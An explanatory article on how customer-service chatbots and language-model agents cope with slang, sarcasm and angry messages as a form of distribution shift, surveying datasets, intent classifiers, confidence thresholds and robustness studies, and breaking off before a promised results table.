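# How customer-facing language models handle sarcasm, slang and emotional messages, and how to test them before deployment

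## What is distribution shift, and why does a customer chatbot meet it?

Banks, shops and other companies use customer-facing language models in their chat windows and automated phone lines to answer questions, look up accounts and sometimes carry out customers' requests. Companies often build and test these models on structured queries, which state one known need clearly, completely and in neutral language. Real customers also use slang and sarcasm, and some are already upset when they get in touch. This is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. Machine learning researchers were studying distribution shift well before anyone built a chatbot on a large language model.

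Take a customer whom a shop has charged twice for one order. The complaint could arrive in any of these forms:

- "You charged me twice for order 4471. Please refund the second payment."
- "Wow, two payments for one order. Great system you've got there."
- "yo u double charged me on 4471 thats wild, run me my money back"
- "THIRD time I'm writing. You took my money TWICE for order 4471 and nobody does anything. Fix it today or I go to my bank."

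To answer the plain message well, the system should find both payments, confirm that one is a duplicate, and start the refund or explain who can. The slang and sarcastic messages require the same work, but the sarcastic one contains no request or order number, so the system has to treat the praise as a complaint, then look through recent orders or ask which one the customer means. The angry message also requires the refund, and the reply should acknowledge the wait. Somebody should find out what happened to the two earlier messages, and a person may need to take over because the customer mentioned the bank.

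### The definition and the three kinds of shift

Write x for what the system receives, here the customer's message, and y for the right answer to it. In a simple system y is a label such as "refund" or "delivery question". For a system that writes its own replies, y stands for whatever a good reply has to accomplish. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of message and right answer, and distribution shift means that

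P(x, y) in training ≠ P(x, y) in use.

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed this definition under the name "dataset shift", for an idea that already had at least six other names in the literature. A joint distribution can be factored as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y), where the bar means "given". The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

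In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and right answers, P(y|x), stays the same. A shop that trained its bot on messages from a web form and then opens a chat channel for phones will receive short, misspelt, slangy messages. "Run me my money back" is still a request for a refund, but the training data contained few or no messages like it.

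Prior shift is a change in P(y), the mix of right answers, while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose that 20% of the training messages were complaints and 80% were questions about order status, and that the phrase "still waiting" appeared in 30% of the complaints and 10% of the questions. A message with that phrase was then a complaint with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.08), about 43%, so "order status" was the better guess. If a courier strike raises complaints to half of all messages, and customers word both types as before, the probability becomes 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, and "order status" is the wrong guess for three in four messages with that phrase.

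Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the correct answer to "I bought this three weeks ago, can I send it back?" changes from yes to no. Changes in language can also cause concept shift, even when the policy stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) gives the example of a word that used to express displeasure and becomes slang for something good.

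*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies the same three kinds of shift to large general models, but calls prior shift "label shift". The boundaries between them are less settled than the formulas suggest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In customer service, the need presumably comes first and produces the words, much as a disease produces symptoms. On their strict reading, a new slang phrase for an old need would therefore count as concept shift, as would a changed returns policy. Grouping the two together is not much help to whoever has to repair the bot. The looser test of whether the right answer to a given message has changed distinguishes the two cases.

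### What slang, anger and sarcasm each change

Slang mostly brings covariate shift, except when words reverse their meaning. Linguists would describe the slang message as a change of register, the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal, casual or clinical. The customer's need is still ordinary, so the message is also an edge case, an input that is rare in the test data but that the system is supposed to handle. Edge cases are a large part of the work in customer service. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support systems of the financial company Nubank, which typically need only 5 to 15 software tools each but face "substantial edge-case diversity" within that narrow scope.

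When customers are angry, the mix of needs shifts along with the wording, because the same event causes both. Customers who write in capitals are probably more likely than others to have had a refund fail already, to want a human being, or to be about to leave. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combined shifts were rarer than the pure kinds, and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve at the time. In 2025, Tamang and colleagues said that shifts often occur together in practice and are intertwined, which seems right for upset customers.

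The angry message also needs a different answer from the plain one, even when the underlying question is the same. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system from the company T-Tech that answers customers' questions about a bank's referral programme. A language model judges the replies and marks one as missing the customer's need if it ignores a request for a human operator or fails to acknowledge negative sentiment, so a polite and accurate statement of the rules can still fail.

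Sarcasm is different again because every word in it may be familiar. "Great system you've got there" is usually praise, and the right response is a thank-you, but after a double charge the right response is a refund. If x is the sentence alone, P(y|x) has changed, which makes this concept shift.

But it counts as concept shift only because x leaves out the context that marks the sarcasm. Let x include the rest of the conversation and the two payments on the account. The right answer to that larger input is the same in training and in use, since praise next to a duplicate charge was a complaint all along. What remains is an uncommon combination of common parts, which is covariate shift. So one remark can be concept shift for a classifier that receives a single sentence and a mere rarity for a system that also has the payment record. Some of the difficulty of sarcasm is therefore a matter of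 engineering, of what the designers let the system see. (Recognising the clue once it is there is a separate problem.)

### Three chatbot designs

How well a chatbot handles each kind of language depends on its design. Companies use three designs, and many combine them.

The oldest kind pairs scripted replies with an intent classifier, which assigns each message to one of a fixed list of customer needs. According to *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025), early service chatbots usually picked an intent such as "Billing Issue" or "Order Status", extracted details such as names and numbers, and passed both to a component that managed the conversation. T-Tech's older bot was of this type. It used classifiers and character patterns to select a branch in a dialogue tree, and the branch either fetched the customer's records or returned a prewritten text. In a 2026 trial, the bot closed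 63.3% of conversations without a human operator.

Such a classifier can output only the labels in its training data. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) split a public set of 150 intents into two halves and trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on one half. It scored 96.8% on that half and 0% on the other. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model that received only the relevant list of labels in its instructions, scored about 94% on both. It also recognised 85.6% of the messages that fitted no label, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa trained on the full set. RoBERTa was still more accurate on a narrow set of flight enquiries, scoring 95.9% to Claude Haiku's 84.1%, and it answered in about two milliseconds, while Claude Haiku took about a second.

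In this design, structured queries can make up most of both the training and test data. Rodrigues and Vas illustrate the task with "what's my balance?", a short, emotionally neutral message with one need. They exclude messages with several needs and conversations of several turns. The angry refund message has at least two needs and refers to earlier contacts.

A newer design fine-tunes a language model, which means continuing its training on a company's own material. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, did this at the telephony company Dialpad with thirteen open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Half of their eight datasets came from transcripts of real customer-support calls, so fine-tuned models can learn from how customers actually talk as well as from structured queries.

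Training can also be narrow in other ways. It may cover only one task. Laskar and colleagues trained a model only to label the outcome of a call, and it scored below 5 out of 100 when they asked it to write summaries or other text. The training data may also be artificial. For one question-answering task, the training examples were simulated while experts wrote the test examples, and the two sets differed in length, formatting and citation style. Full fine-tuning on the simulated set lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, from 49.0 to 39.6 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. The training set had only 200 examples, so its small size may have contributed as much to the drop as the shift did.

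Selection of training data is a third source of shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues count it among the main causes in general. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained ByteDance's service model on dialogues from top-performing human staff, identified by high resolution rates and five-star ratings. This is a sensible way to find good answers, but it may also leave the training data with fewer conversations in which the customer stayed furious to the end.

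Transcripts also create a subtler mismatch, because human operators can draw on information that the model does not receive. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from operators' replies against the documents and records available to their system, and could fully verify only 74.8%. Many of the others relied on customer records that the system could not access. A model that imitates such replies learns to assert things it cannot check.

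The third design is a general language model with retrieval and tools. Retrieval finds documents for the model to answer from, such as the help centre page about duplicate charges. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, for example to list a customer's payments or cancel an order, and a language model that acts through such calls is a tool-using agent. In T-Tech's newer system, for example, the model receives the conversation up to the customer's last message, chooses a tool, receives the result, and then either chooses another tool or stops. It stops by answering, asking a clarifying question, handing over to a human, or returning the customer to general routing. Its seven tools only read information, so a similar agent in the shop could find the duplicate payment but would have to pass the refund to a person.

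In a randomised test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, this agent closed 80.8% without an operator, against 63.3% for the old bot. Stoianov and colleagues point out that a closed conversation may still leave the problem unsolved, but the share of customers who came back within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%. The agent runs on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that T-Tech trained further on its own support conversations, so it is also partly a fine-tuned design. Such mixed designs are common. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), for example, describes a deployed service in which intent routing, a search over frequently asked questions, fixed business rules and a language model contribute to one decision.

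### Broad pretraining and the narrow parts around it

The old classifier failed on slang and anger because such language was new to it. That explanation is mostly wrong for a general language model, which is pretrained on enormous quantities of web text, much of it informal, before any company adapts it. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large web corpus into 24 formats, including comment sections, question-and-answer forums, user reviews and customer support pages. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) counted another open corpus by register and found about 314 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from discussion forums, 416 billion of opinionated text, and 695 billion from encyclopedias and information sites. These figures are not shares of a whole, because a document can carry more than one label, but they still represent far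 more complaint and banter than any company's transcripts could supply.

Developers filter this text before training models on it, which changes the mix. Myntti and colleagues trained small models of 1.7 billion parameters on separate registers and found that discussion forums and speech gave clearly weaker results on standard benchmarks than instructions or descriptions did. Those benchmarks mainly test knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who follows them has some reason to cut text in which people complain and joke. However, when Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix that best suited one popular knowledge test, they found that it included more text from question-and-answer forums. A slangy request for a refund is surely a mild covariate shift, and Tamang and colleagues conclude that broad training gives language models some resilience to mild shifts. They also conclude that performance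 can drop abruptly under a severe one, such as a move into highly specialised jargon.

The parts around the model have had no such training. Companies write them for one service, usually with a cooperative customer in mind. At Nubank these parts include written instructions, step-by-step routines that staff adapt from the operating procedures for human agents, and prewritten reply templates. In one routine for a missing card, the agent greets the customer and outlines the case, fetches the delivery data, asks about the type of address, and offers a new card if the problem remains. A customer asking for help a third time may have to repeat all these steps unless someone has planned for that case.

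One of T-Tech's tools searches for a missing referral and needs the friend's name and phone number, the product, and the customer's role in the referral. An upset customer's one-line message will include none of the details that a structured query could supply, so success depends on whether the agent asks for them.

Retrieval can also fail on unfamiliar wording. T-Tech's search looks for the literal characters of a query, so "run me my money back" will never match a page headed "Refunds". In that system the model writes the search terms itself, usually as short keywords, so it has a chance to translate the customer's slang. Systems that pass the customer's words straight to the search lack this step. *Out of Style* (2025) tested nine language models with the same retrieval component on benchmark questions rewritten to be less formal, more polite, harder to read or ungrammatical. Scores for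 matching the correct answer fell by an average of 16.5% relative to the original wording.

Whether anyone notices the shift depends on the tests. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that most benchmarks for such systems represent each task with a single standard request. Gao and colleagues object that the best-known benchmarks for service agents focus on completed tasks and correct tool calls. An agent can do well on both without ever meeting an irritated customer. Some companies do better. Nubank scores new versions on real conversations, simulated ones, or both, and T-Tech drew its 500 test cases at random from conversations that its old bot had passed to human operators. Such a sample contains real slang and real anger, but it leaves out everything the old bot could handle.

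T-Tech also had professional assessors review 674 of the agent's answers. One error they found was ignoring a customer's frustration. The company then trained the agent with penalties for the most frequent errors and for missing the customer's need. The share of outcomes that addressed that need rose by 10 percentage points with the same base model. Because the penalties covered much besides frustration, it's unclear how much of the gain came from handling frustration better.

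## How does training on structured queries make a chatbot fail?

Few companies publish their customers' messages, so for years researchers who built service chatbots relied on a handful of public datasets. MultiWOZ (2018) contains whole conversations, and researchers used it mainly for systems that make bookings. CLINC150 (2019) and BANKING77 (2020) contain single messages for intent classifiers. Most of the messages in these three datasets are structured queries, largely because of how researchers collected and cleaned them.

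### How researchers collected the standard datasets

For *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), 1,249 crowd workers typed 10,438 conversations between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. One worker played the tourist and another played the clerk, who searched a database by filling in a web form. Researchers call this set-up Wizard of Oz because a person does the machine's work. The tourist followed written instructions, such as to find a four-star hotel in the centre of town with free wifi, book it for three people and five nights from Monday, and get a reference number. The instructions also included alternatives for failed searches, such as asking for British food if no restaurant served Australasian food.

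The people who wrote the messages in MultiWOZ knew what they needed, had just read it in complete sentences, and lost nothing if the booking failed. The researchers also used automatic checks to find very short messages and short conversations, which they corrected or deleted. This was a sensible way to catch careless work, but real customers also write very short messages.

As a result, the customers in the dataset are rarely rude. In *Are Current Task-oriented Dialogue Systems Able to Satisfy Impolite Users?*, Hu, Lee and Chen (2022) ran an automatic politeness classifier over the user turns in MultiWOZ 2.2, a later version of the dataset, and it rated 99% of them polite. The classifier was trained on requests from Wikipedia, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but human labels also support this. In *EmoWOZ*, Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers label the emotion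 in each user turn of MultiWOZ. About 72% of the turns were neutral, 24% were satisfied, only 1.3% were dissatisfied, and 44 of some 71,500 were abusive.

Feng and colleagues then collected 996 more conversations in which people attempted similar tasks with a machine instead of the clerk. Users wrote about half as much per turn (5.7 tokens, compared with 11.6) and were dissatisfied in 34.8% of their turns. The machine also performed poorly. It succeeded 55% of the time with simulated users at the start, and human users put its success rate at 73% by the end. The dissatisfaction rate therefore mixes the effect of talking to a machine with the effect of getting poor service from one, but customers of a weak chatbot experience both.

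Feng and colleagues also tested the shift directly by training an emotion classifier on MultiWOZ alone and applying it to the conversations with the machine. Its F1 score for dissatisfaction, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 7.7 out of 100. The same model scored 75.7 after training on conversations with the machine. Dissatisfaction is hard to detect partly because people often repeat or correct themselves instead of saying they are dissatisfied. One user wrote, "I just mentioned that I would like to leave by 9:15 please," and all five emotion classifiers in the study labelled the message neutral.

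CLINC150 has a different origin. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers 20 cents a task to write questions and commands for an imagined AI assistant, rephrase messages, and respond to short scenarios. The dataset contains 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, from bank transfers to food storage, and another 1,200 that fit none of the intents. Some are informal, such as "nuke all items on my todo list". But the workers had no problem of their own to solve, and the researchers put every message in lower case and removed the punctuation at the end, so the dataset lacks capitals and closing rows of exclamation marks, two of the clearest signs of an angry customer.

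BANKING77 is closer to real customer service. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) describe its 13,083 messages as customer service queries, but do not say how they gathered them. The messages average 12 words, against 8 in CLINC150, and include complaints. One customer reports that a top-up seemed complete but the money has gone again, and adds "what's up with that?" Each message has exactly one of 77 banking labels, and the set has no messages that a system should decline to classify. A classifier can therefore score well on BANKING77 without handling two needs at once or recognising a request it cannot serve.

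### From unfamiliar wording to a confident wrong label

Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, set out the usual design of an intent classifier. First, an encoder such as BERT, a small language model from 2018, converts the message into a vector *h*, here a list of 768 numbers. The classifier then computes a score for each intent, z = Wh + b, where the numbers in W and b come from training. Finally, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With K intents, the probability of intent k is

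p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

The classifier outputs the intent with the highest probability. Because the probabilities of the known intents always add up to 1, it assigns every message to one of them, even when none fits.

Take the sarcastic message about the double charge: "Wow, two payments for one order. Great system you've got there." Suppose that the shop's classifier has only three intents, and that "wow" and "great" appeared in its training data almost exclusively in compliments. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

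| Intent | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11% |
| Order status | 0.5 | 1.65 | 7% |
| Compliment | 3.0 | 20.09 | 82% |

The customer gets a thank-you, and the log records a confident decision. Subtracting 8 from every score, which gives −7, −7.5 and −5, would not change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels out of the fraction. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so a message that fits every intent badly can receive the same 82% as one that fits a single intent well. The exponential function also magnifies small differences. A lead of 2 points makes an intent about 7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 4 points about 55 times.

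Slang can produce the same result for a different reason. If the training data contained nothing like "run me my money back", training never adjusted the scores for such a message. The scores may still be right if the encoder places the phrase near "give me my money back". Otherwise, the highest score is partly accidental, but softmax converts it into a probability just as it would any other score.

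Researchers have known about this overconfidence for a decade. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They also trained a model on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech and then gave it tweets. Its average confidence was 81%, despite the drastic change in register.

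Zhang and colleagues took a banking question about when a water bill was due, an intent they had kept out of the training data. They blanked out the words it shared with a similar intent, leaving little except "what day" and "my water". RoBERTa still classified it as a question about the amount of a bill, with a probability of 0.84.

### What a confidence threshold can and cannot do

The standard remedy is to act on the top label only if its probability exceeds a threshold, δ. Otherwise the system treats the message as out of scope, meaning it matches no supported intent, and sends a standard reply or transfers the customer to a human operator. With δ = 0.9, the sarcastic message above would no longer get a thank-you, but the system would also fail to act on a plain refund request that scored 0.85.

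The method works to some extent because a model tends to assign lower probabilities to its predictions on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, the newspaper-trained model was more confident about a random newspaper word than a random word from a tweet 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For words from blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, the figure was only 61%.

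Larson and colleagues tuned a threshold for rejecting out-of-scope requests with BERT on CLINC150, a service dataset. The classifier labelled 96.2% of the supported requests correctly but caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope ones. When they instead trained BERT with an extra "out-of-scope" label, it caught 40.3% with 100 examples of such messages and 59.2% with 250. More examples helped, but nobody can collect examples of everything customers might ask.

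Those out-of-scope messages were also fairly easy to spot, because most had nothing to do with banking. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found only four that did. A bank's customers mostly ask about banking, so the researchers built a harder test by removing 27 of BANKING77's 77 intents from the training data. With ten training examples for each remaining intent, RoBERTa caught 94.0% of the unrelated messages but only 79.1% of the banking requests it had no label for. In the harder test, it also labelled only 59.7% of the supported requests correctly, and nearly half of the messages it rejected were ones it should have handled. Ten examples per intent is very few, and a company with more data should do better.

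The method is still in use. *DROID* (2025), a system for detecting out-of-scope messages, relies on a single threshold, which its developers set using only supported requests. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) shows that the trade-off persists. One hosted model, with a threshold that kept errors on supported requests near 5%, handled 92% of those requests but accepted 31% of the out-of-scope ones. Two smaller models, Kev-9B and Nimble-9B, accepted 3% or less of the out-of-scope messages but handled only 61% and 66% of the supported requests.

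Adding an explicit "none of these" option reduced false acceptances to 19.5% for the hosted model and from 16.5% to 3.5% for Qwen3.6-27B. But a model that is good at catching out-of-scope messages may be worse at labelling supported requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat RoBERTa at catching out-of-scope messages in the comparison by Rodrigues and Vas, but it labelled 89.2% of supported requests correctly, against RoBERTa's 96.0%.

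However, all this addresses a different problem from slang or anger. A refund request in slang is within scope, so rejecting it is also a mistake, though less harmful than thanking the customer for a complaint. Larson and colleagues consider such rejections less problematic because the fallback reply prompts the user to try again. That is reasonable for a calm customer who has time, but someone writing for the third time should probably go straight to a person.

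The test sets have the same gap. Larson and colleagues deliberately made their out-of-scope messages similar in style to the supported ones, so the scores measure how well a classifier recognises unsupported requests written in a familiar style. They provide almost no evidence of whether it would understand a supported request worded in an unfamiliar way.

### Classifiers that learn from real messages

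A classifier trained on messy language can handle much of it. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic to Native*, built a dataset from the customer service logs of the delivery company J&T Express. They trained several small models on real queries in English, Spanish and Arabic, then tested them in Chinese, Indonesian and Thai. Each test had two versions, one in clean machine translation and one in native phrasing, with customers' shorthand, misspellings and colloquial wording.

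Accuracy was usually one to three points lower on the native version, though in a few cases it was higher. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy in Chinese, for instance, fell from 94.8% to 93.3% on the 17-intent task. Even this small gap may overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers built the clean version only from messages that two large models had already classified correctly. On the other hand, they had removed malformed queries and messages without a clear intent from the whole dataset, which probably took out much of the sarcasm.

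Some companies deliberately include informal language in their training data. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a Malaysian bank's intent classifier fine-tuned on about 100,000 examples with typos, informal phrasing and mixed languages. One example, "tsfr 200 to bank acc", has the label "payment".

Models that have had no training on a company's messages vary much more. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 28 reasonably accurate open models on a public set of commands for assistants. Typos cost Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1.3 percentage points and the other competitive models between 6.9 and 26. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean text, yet it lost nearly nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so a clean test would have favoured the more fragile of the two. (The researchers generated the typos only once, so the exact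 ranking may not hold.)

Converting the messages to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models, probably because the test set was already in lower case rather than because the models were robust to the change.

### Rude customers and the booking systems of 2022

An intent classifier makes one decision, but a booking system has to keep track of a request over many turns. Hu and colleagues ran the first large test of how rudeness affects such systems. They recruited eight native English speakers to rewrite the customer's side of 1,573 MultiWOZ conversations, 10,667 messages in all, while keeping the content. The writers worked from six scenarios, including one with a sarcastic customer in a bad mood and another with a customer getting in touch for the third time after receiving wrong information.

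The writers then rated one another's work on five-point scales. The rewrites averaged 1.96 for politeness, where 1 is the rudest, and 4.68 for preserving the content.

The researchers gave both versions to six systems that had learned from MultiWOZ. Two of them, UBAR and AuGPT, were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The main measure was a combined score:

combined = (inform + success) / 2 + BLEU.

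"Inform" is the percentage of conversations in which the system offers something that meets the customer's requirements, such as a hotel. "Success" is the percentage in which it also provides all the information the customer requested. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the replies matches the human clerk's. Every system did worse with the rude customers, and the combined score fell by between 7.5% (AuGPT) and 15.8% (PPTOD).

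| System | Combined score: original | Rude | Rude, after extra training | Success: original | Rude | Rude, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 85.8 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 57.6% | 52.5% | 50.3% |
| LABES | 85.4 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 59.1% | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| MinTL | 89.2 | 80.1 | 83.3 | 62.2% | 54.9% | 51.2% |
| UBAR | 92.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 68.3% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| AuGPT | 84.0 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 56.6% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
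| PPTOD | 93.1 | 78.4 | 85.2 | 66.1% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

In one conversation about a taxi, the customer's original message is "Pick me up from the hotel." The rude version is "From the hotel. Where else? Don't waste my time, OK?" None of the six systems booked the taxi. UBAR replied "You are welcome. Enjoy your stay. Goodbye." MinTL asked whether it could help with anything else, LABES asked the customer to restate the request, and the other three said they could not help or did not know.

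The example also shows a weakness of the experiment. The rude message adds two sentences unrelated to the booking and omits the words "pick me up", so a system has to infer the request from earlier turns. Hu and colleagues found that PPTOD's performance fell most on the longest rewrites, and also fell a lot on those furthest in meaning from the originals. Length and paraphrase therefore probably caused some of the drop attributed to rudeness. This may not matter much to a company, since angry customers do ramble and leave things out.

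When the researchers sorted the conversations into five equal groups by politeness, PPTOD's combined score fell furthest in the second-rudest group, not the rudest. In one conversation from the rudest group, the customer called the agent an idiot and a clown but also said plainly that the train should leave after 15:30 and go to Peterborough. PPTOD gave correct information in some of its replies. In a conversation from the second-rudest group, a customer who had a taxi but no details of it asked, "How do you expect me to contact the driver?" PPTOD replied that it was unable to make the booking.

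Hu and colleagues suggest that such sharp but less abusive expressions are more complex and therefore more confusing. In other words, a reproach often contains the request itself, so a system can't safely ignore it as it can an insult. Two conversations are too few to confirm this explanation, but it would also fit sarcasm.

Training on rude messages raised all six systems' combined scores on the rude test but lowered their success scores, the measure closest to what a customer wants. Because writing rude messages by hand is expensive, the researchers fine-tuned another language model, T5-large, on their pairs of polite and rude messages and used it to make the rest of MultiWOZ rude. In every system trained with this extra data, the average of inform and success fell slightly. The entire improvement in the combined score came from BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches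 the human clerk's.

Human judges rated UBAR and PPTOD more generously. Across 50 conversations, they put UBAR's success rate at 80% with the original customers, 70% with the rude ones and 72% after the extra training. PPTOD's rates were 78%, 64% and 68%. These results confirm that rudeness did harm, but UBAR's two-point gain from the extra training amounts to one conversation. In the taxi example, the extra training clearly worked for four of the six systems, which went on to arrange a car, while LABES started talking about trains.

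These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all six systems were far smaller than today's general models and had learned their task from a dataset with almost no rude customers. But a combined score could again hide a fall in completed tasks for any system that developers judge partly on how its replies sound.

### Do customers write differently to a machine?

Some companies have transcripts of real customers, usually talking to human staff. These are a much better source than MultiWOZ, but customers may write differently to a bot. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) studied this at Amazon. They compared messages customers sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots based on language models, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024, to score the messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

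Customers' messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to chatbots, 5.3% higher for grammar, and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The messages did not differ significantly in clarity, amount of useful information, or intensity of emotion.

That last finding seems to conflict with the many dissatisfied turns that Feng and colleagues recorded, but timing probably explains most of the difference. Zhang and Yu looked at the stage when a system is still working out what the customer needs and has had little chance to fail. The users in the earlier experiment had been struggling with a poor system, sometimes for dozens of turns.

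Zhang and Yu then tested whether the difference in style affects an intent classifier. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on about 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles, terse and polished. In their terse example, a polite request for help with flights and hotels for a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?"

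| Change from the original set-up | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on terse rewrites only | −2.6% |
| Train on polished rewrites only | −1.8% |
| Train on originals and both kinds of rewrite | +2.9% |
| Keep the original training, rewrite customers' messages at run time | −1.9% |

Training on terse messages alone made the classifier worse at understanding customers, even though customers write tersely to chatbots. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs a variety of styles. They may well be right, but the mixed set also contained more examples than any other set, and they did not test whether the same number of examples in one style would have helped as much. Polished messages also seem to have dominated the mixed set, because its average grammar score was 35% above that of the originals, while an even mix would have scored about 14% above.

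Run-time rewriting has the advantage of requiring no retraining. In this experiment, Claude reworded messages that scored low on any of the three style measures so that they resembled what customers write to humans. Zhang and Yu think the rewriting removed or obscured small cues to what the customer needed. For example, a tidy paraphrase might reduce "THIRD time I'm writing" to a request for a refund.

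The effects are small, and outsiders cannot check them because Amazon's data are private and the paper gives only relative changes. If the original accuracy was 80%, for example, a 2.9% gain would mean about 31 more correct messages out of 1,357. The classifier was small by current standards, and a larger model might be less sensitive to style. These limited results suggest adding varied wording to the original messages rather than replacing them, and testing any rewriting step before relying on it.

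A more recent study appears to contradict the idea that people write differently to machines. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined whether people adapt their language to a chatbot as they would to another person. The data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a given feature, such as using a negative word, the study calculates

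convergence = P(the reply has the feature, given that the previous message had it) − P(the reply has the feature).

If someone uses negatives in 20% of all replies but in 25% of replies to messages that contain one, the convergence is 0.05. English-speaking ChatGPT users averaged 0.035 across nine classes of common function words, compared with averages of 0.020 to 0.036 in two sets of conversations between people. For common nouns, the users averaged 0.141, slightly above the 0.103 to 0.132 found between people. ChatGPT echoed its users far more, at 0.068 for function words and 0.442 for nouns. Blevins concludes that people adapt their wording to language models much as they do to one another.

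The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Zhang and Yu compare the overall level of politeness and grammar. Blevins measures how much people echo the message they have just read, and subtracts each person's usual rate, which removes any difference in overall level. A customer could be curt to a chatbot throughout and still pick up its wording at the normal rate.

A company deciding whether transcripts of human agents are good enough for training needs to know the overall level, so Zhang and Yu's result is the relevant one despite its limits. People in the two studies also wrote for different reasons. WildChat's users were asking ChatGPT about all kinds of subjects, while Amazon's customers wanted a company to do something for them.

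## Do current agents do less when the same request is worded differently?

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested email assistants to see whether current general models share the weaknesses that Hu and colleagues found in booking systems in 2022. They found that current agents still complete less of the same work when requests are worded in certain ways. Indirect and formal requests reduced the amount completed the most, while casual ones made little difference.

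Chen and colleagues used a paired rewrite test, which gives a system the same request in two wordings and compares the outcomes. Their main results are for gpt-5.6-terra, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as "a balanced model for everyday work". It ranks between OpenAI's flagship and a cheaper model, so a company might plausibly choose it for customer service.

### Rewriting the request without changing the task

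The requests came from three existing benchmarks. The researchers used 400 EnronQA questions about people's emails, which the system answers after retrieving five emails from the user's inbox. They also used the 50 conversations with a tool-using agent in ToolTalk's hard set. A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. The third set was 90 email tasks from WorkBench, such as changing a particular record. The agent works in a simulated office, and it fails the task if any detail of the office's final state is wrong.

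A smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, rewrote each request in ten styles, one for each end of five axes: directness, formality, verbosity, emotion and grammar. Four of the axes have a plain end (direct, concise, calm or grammatical), which serves as a control because a plain rewrite should change very little. Formality has no plain end, so the formal and casual styles both count as tests.

For each of the six marked styles, the model wrote six candidates with different framings. An indirect rewrite might state a wish, mention missing information, or say that someone else had asked. In the shop's double-charge example, "Refund the second payment on order 4471" could become "I was hoping to have the second payment on 4471 back by now." The model was instructed to write casual rewrites in lower case, with short forms such as "pls" and "lmk" and light slang. For emotionally charged rewrites, it had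 to imagine being under pressure, for example after asking twice and hearing nothing.

A program then rejected any candidate that had lost a number or a protected detail such as an address. Another model, gpt-5.4, judged whether each candidate still requested exactly the same thing and had the intended style. For most of the marked styles, it also judged whether a real person might have written the message. To test these judgements, two of the researchers labelled the same 120 rewrites. They agreed with each other on intent every time, and on style and human-likeness about 80% of the time.

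The four dialect versions came from a program that applies documented grammatical features of Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. The researchers ran it at its highest density to create a worst case, so these results are weak evidence of how the agents would treat typical speakers.

### Indirect and formal requests did the most harm

The table gives the scores of gpt-5.6-terra with the original requests, and the change in percentage points for each rewrite.

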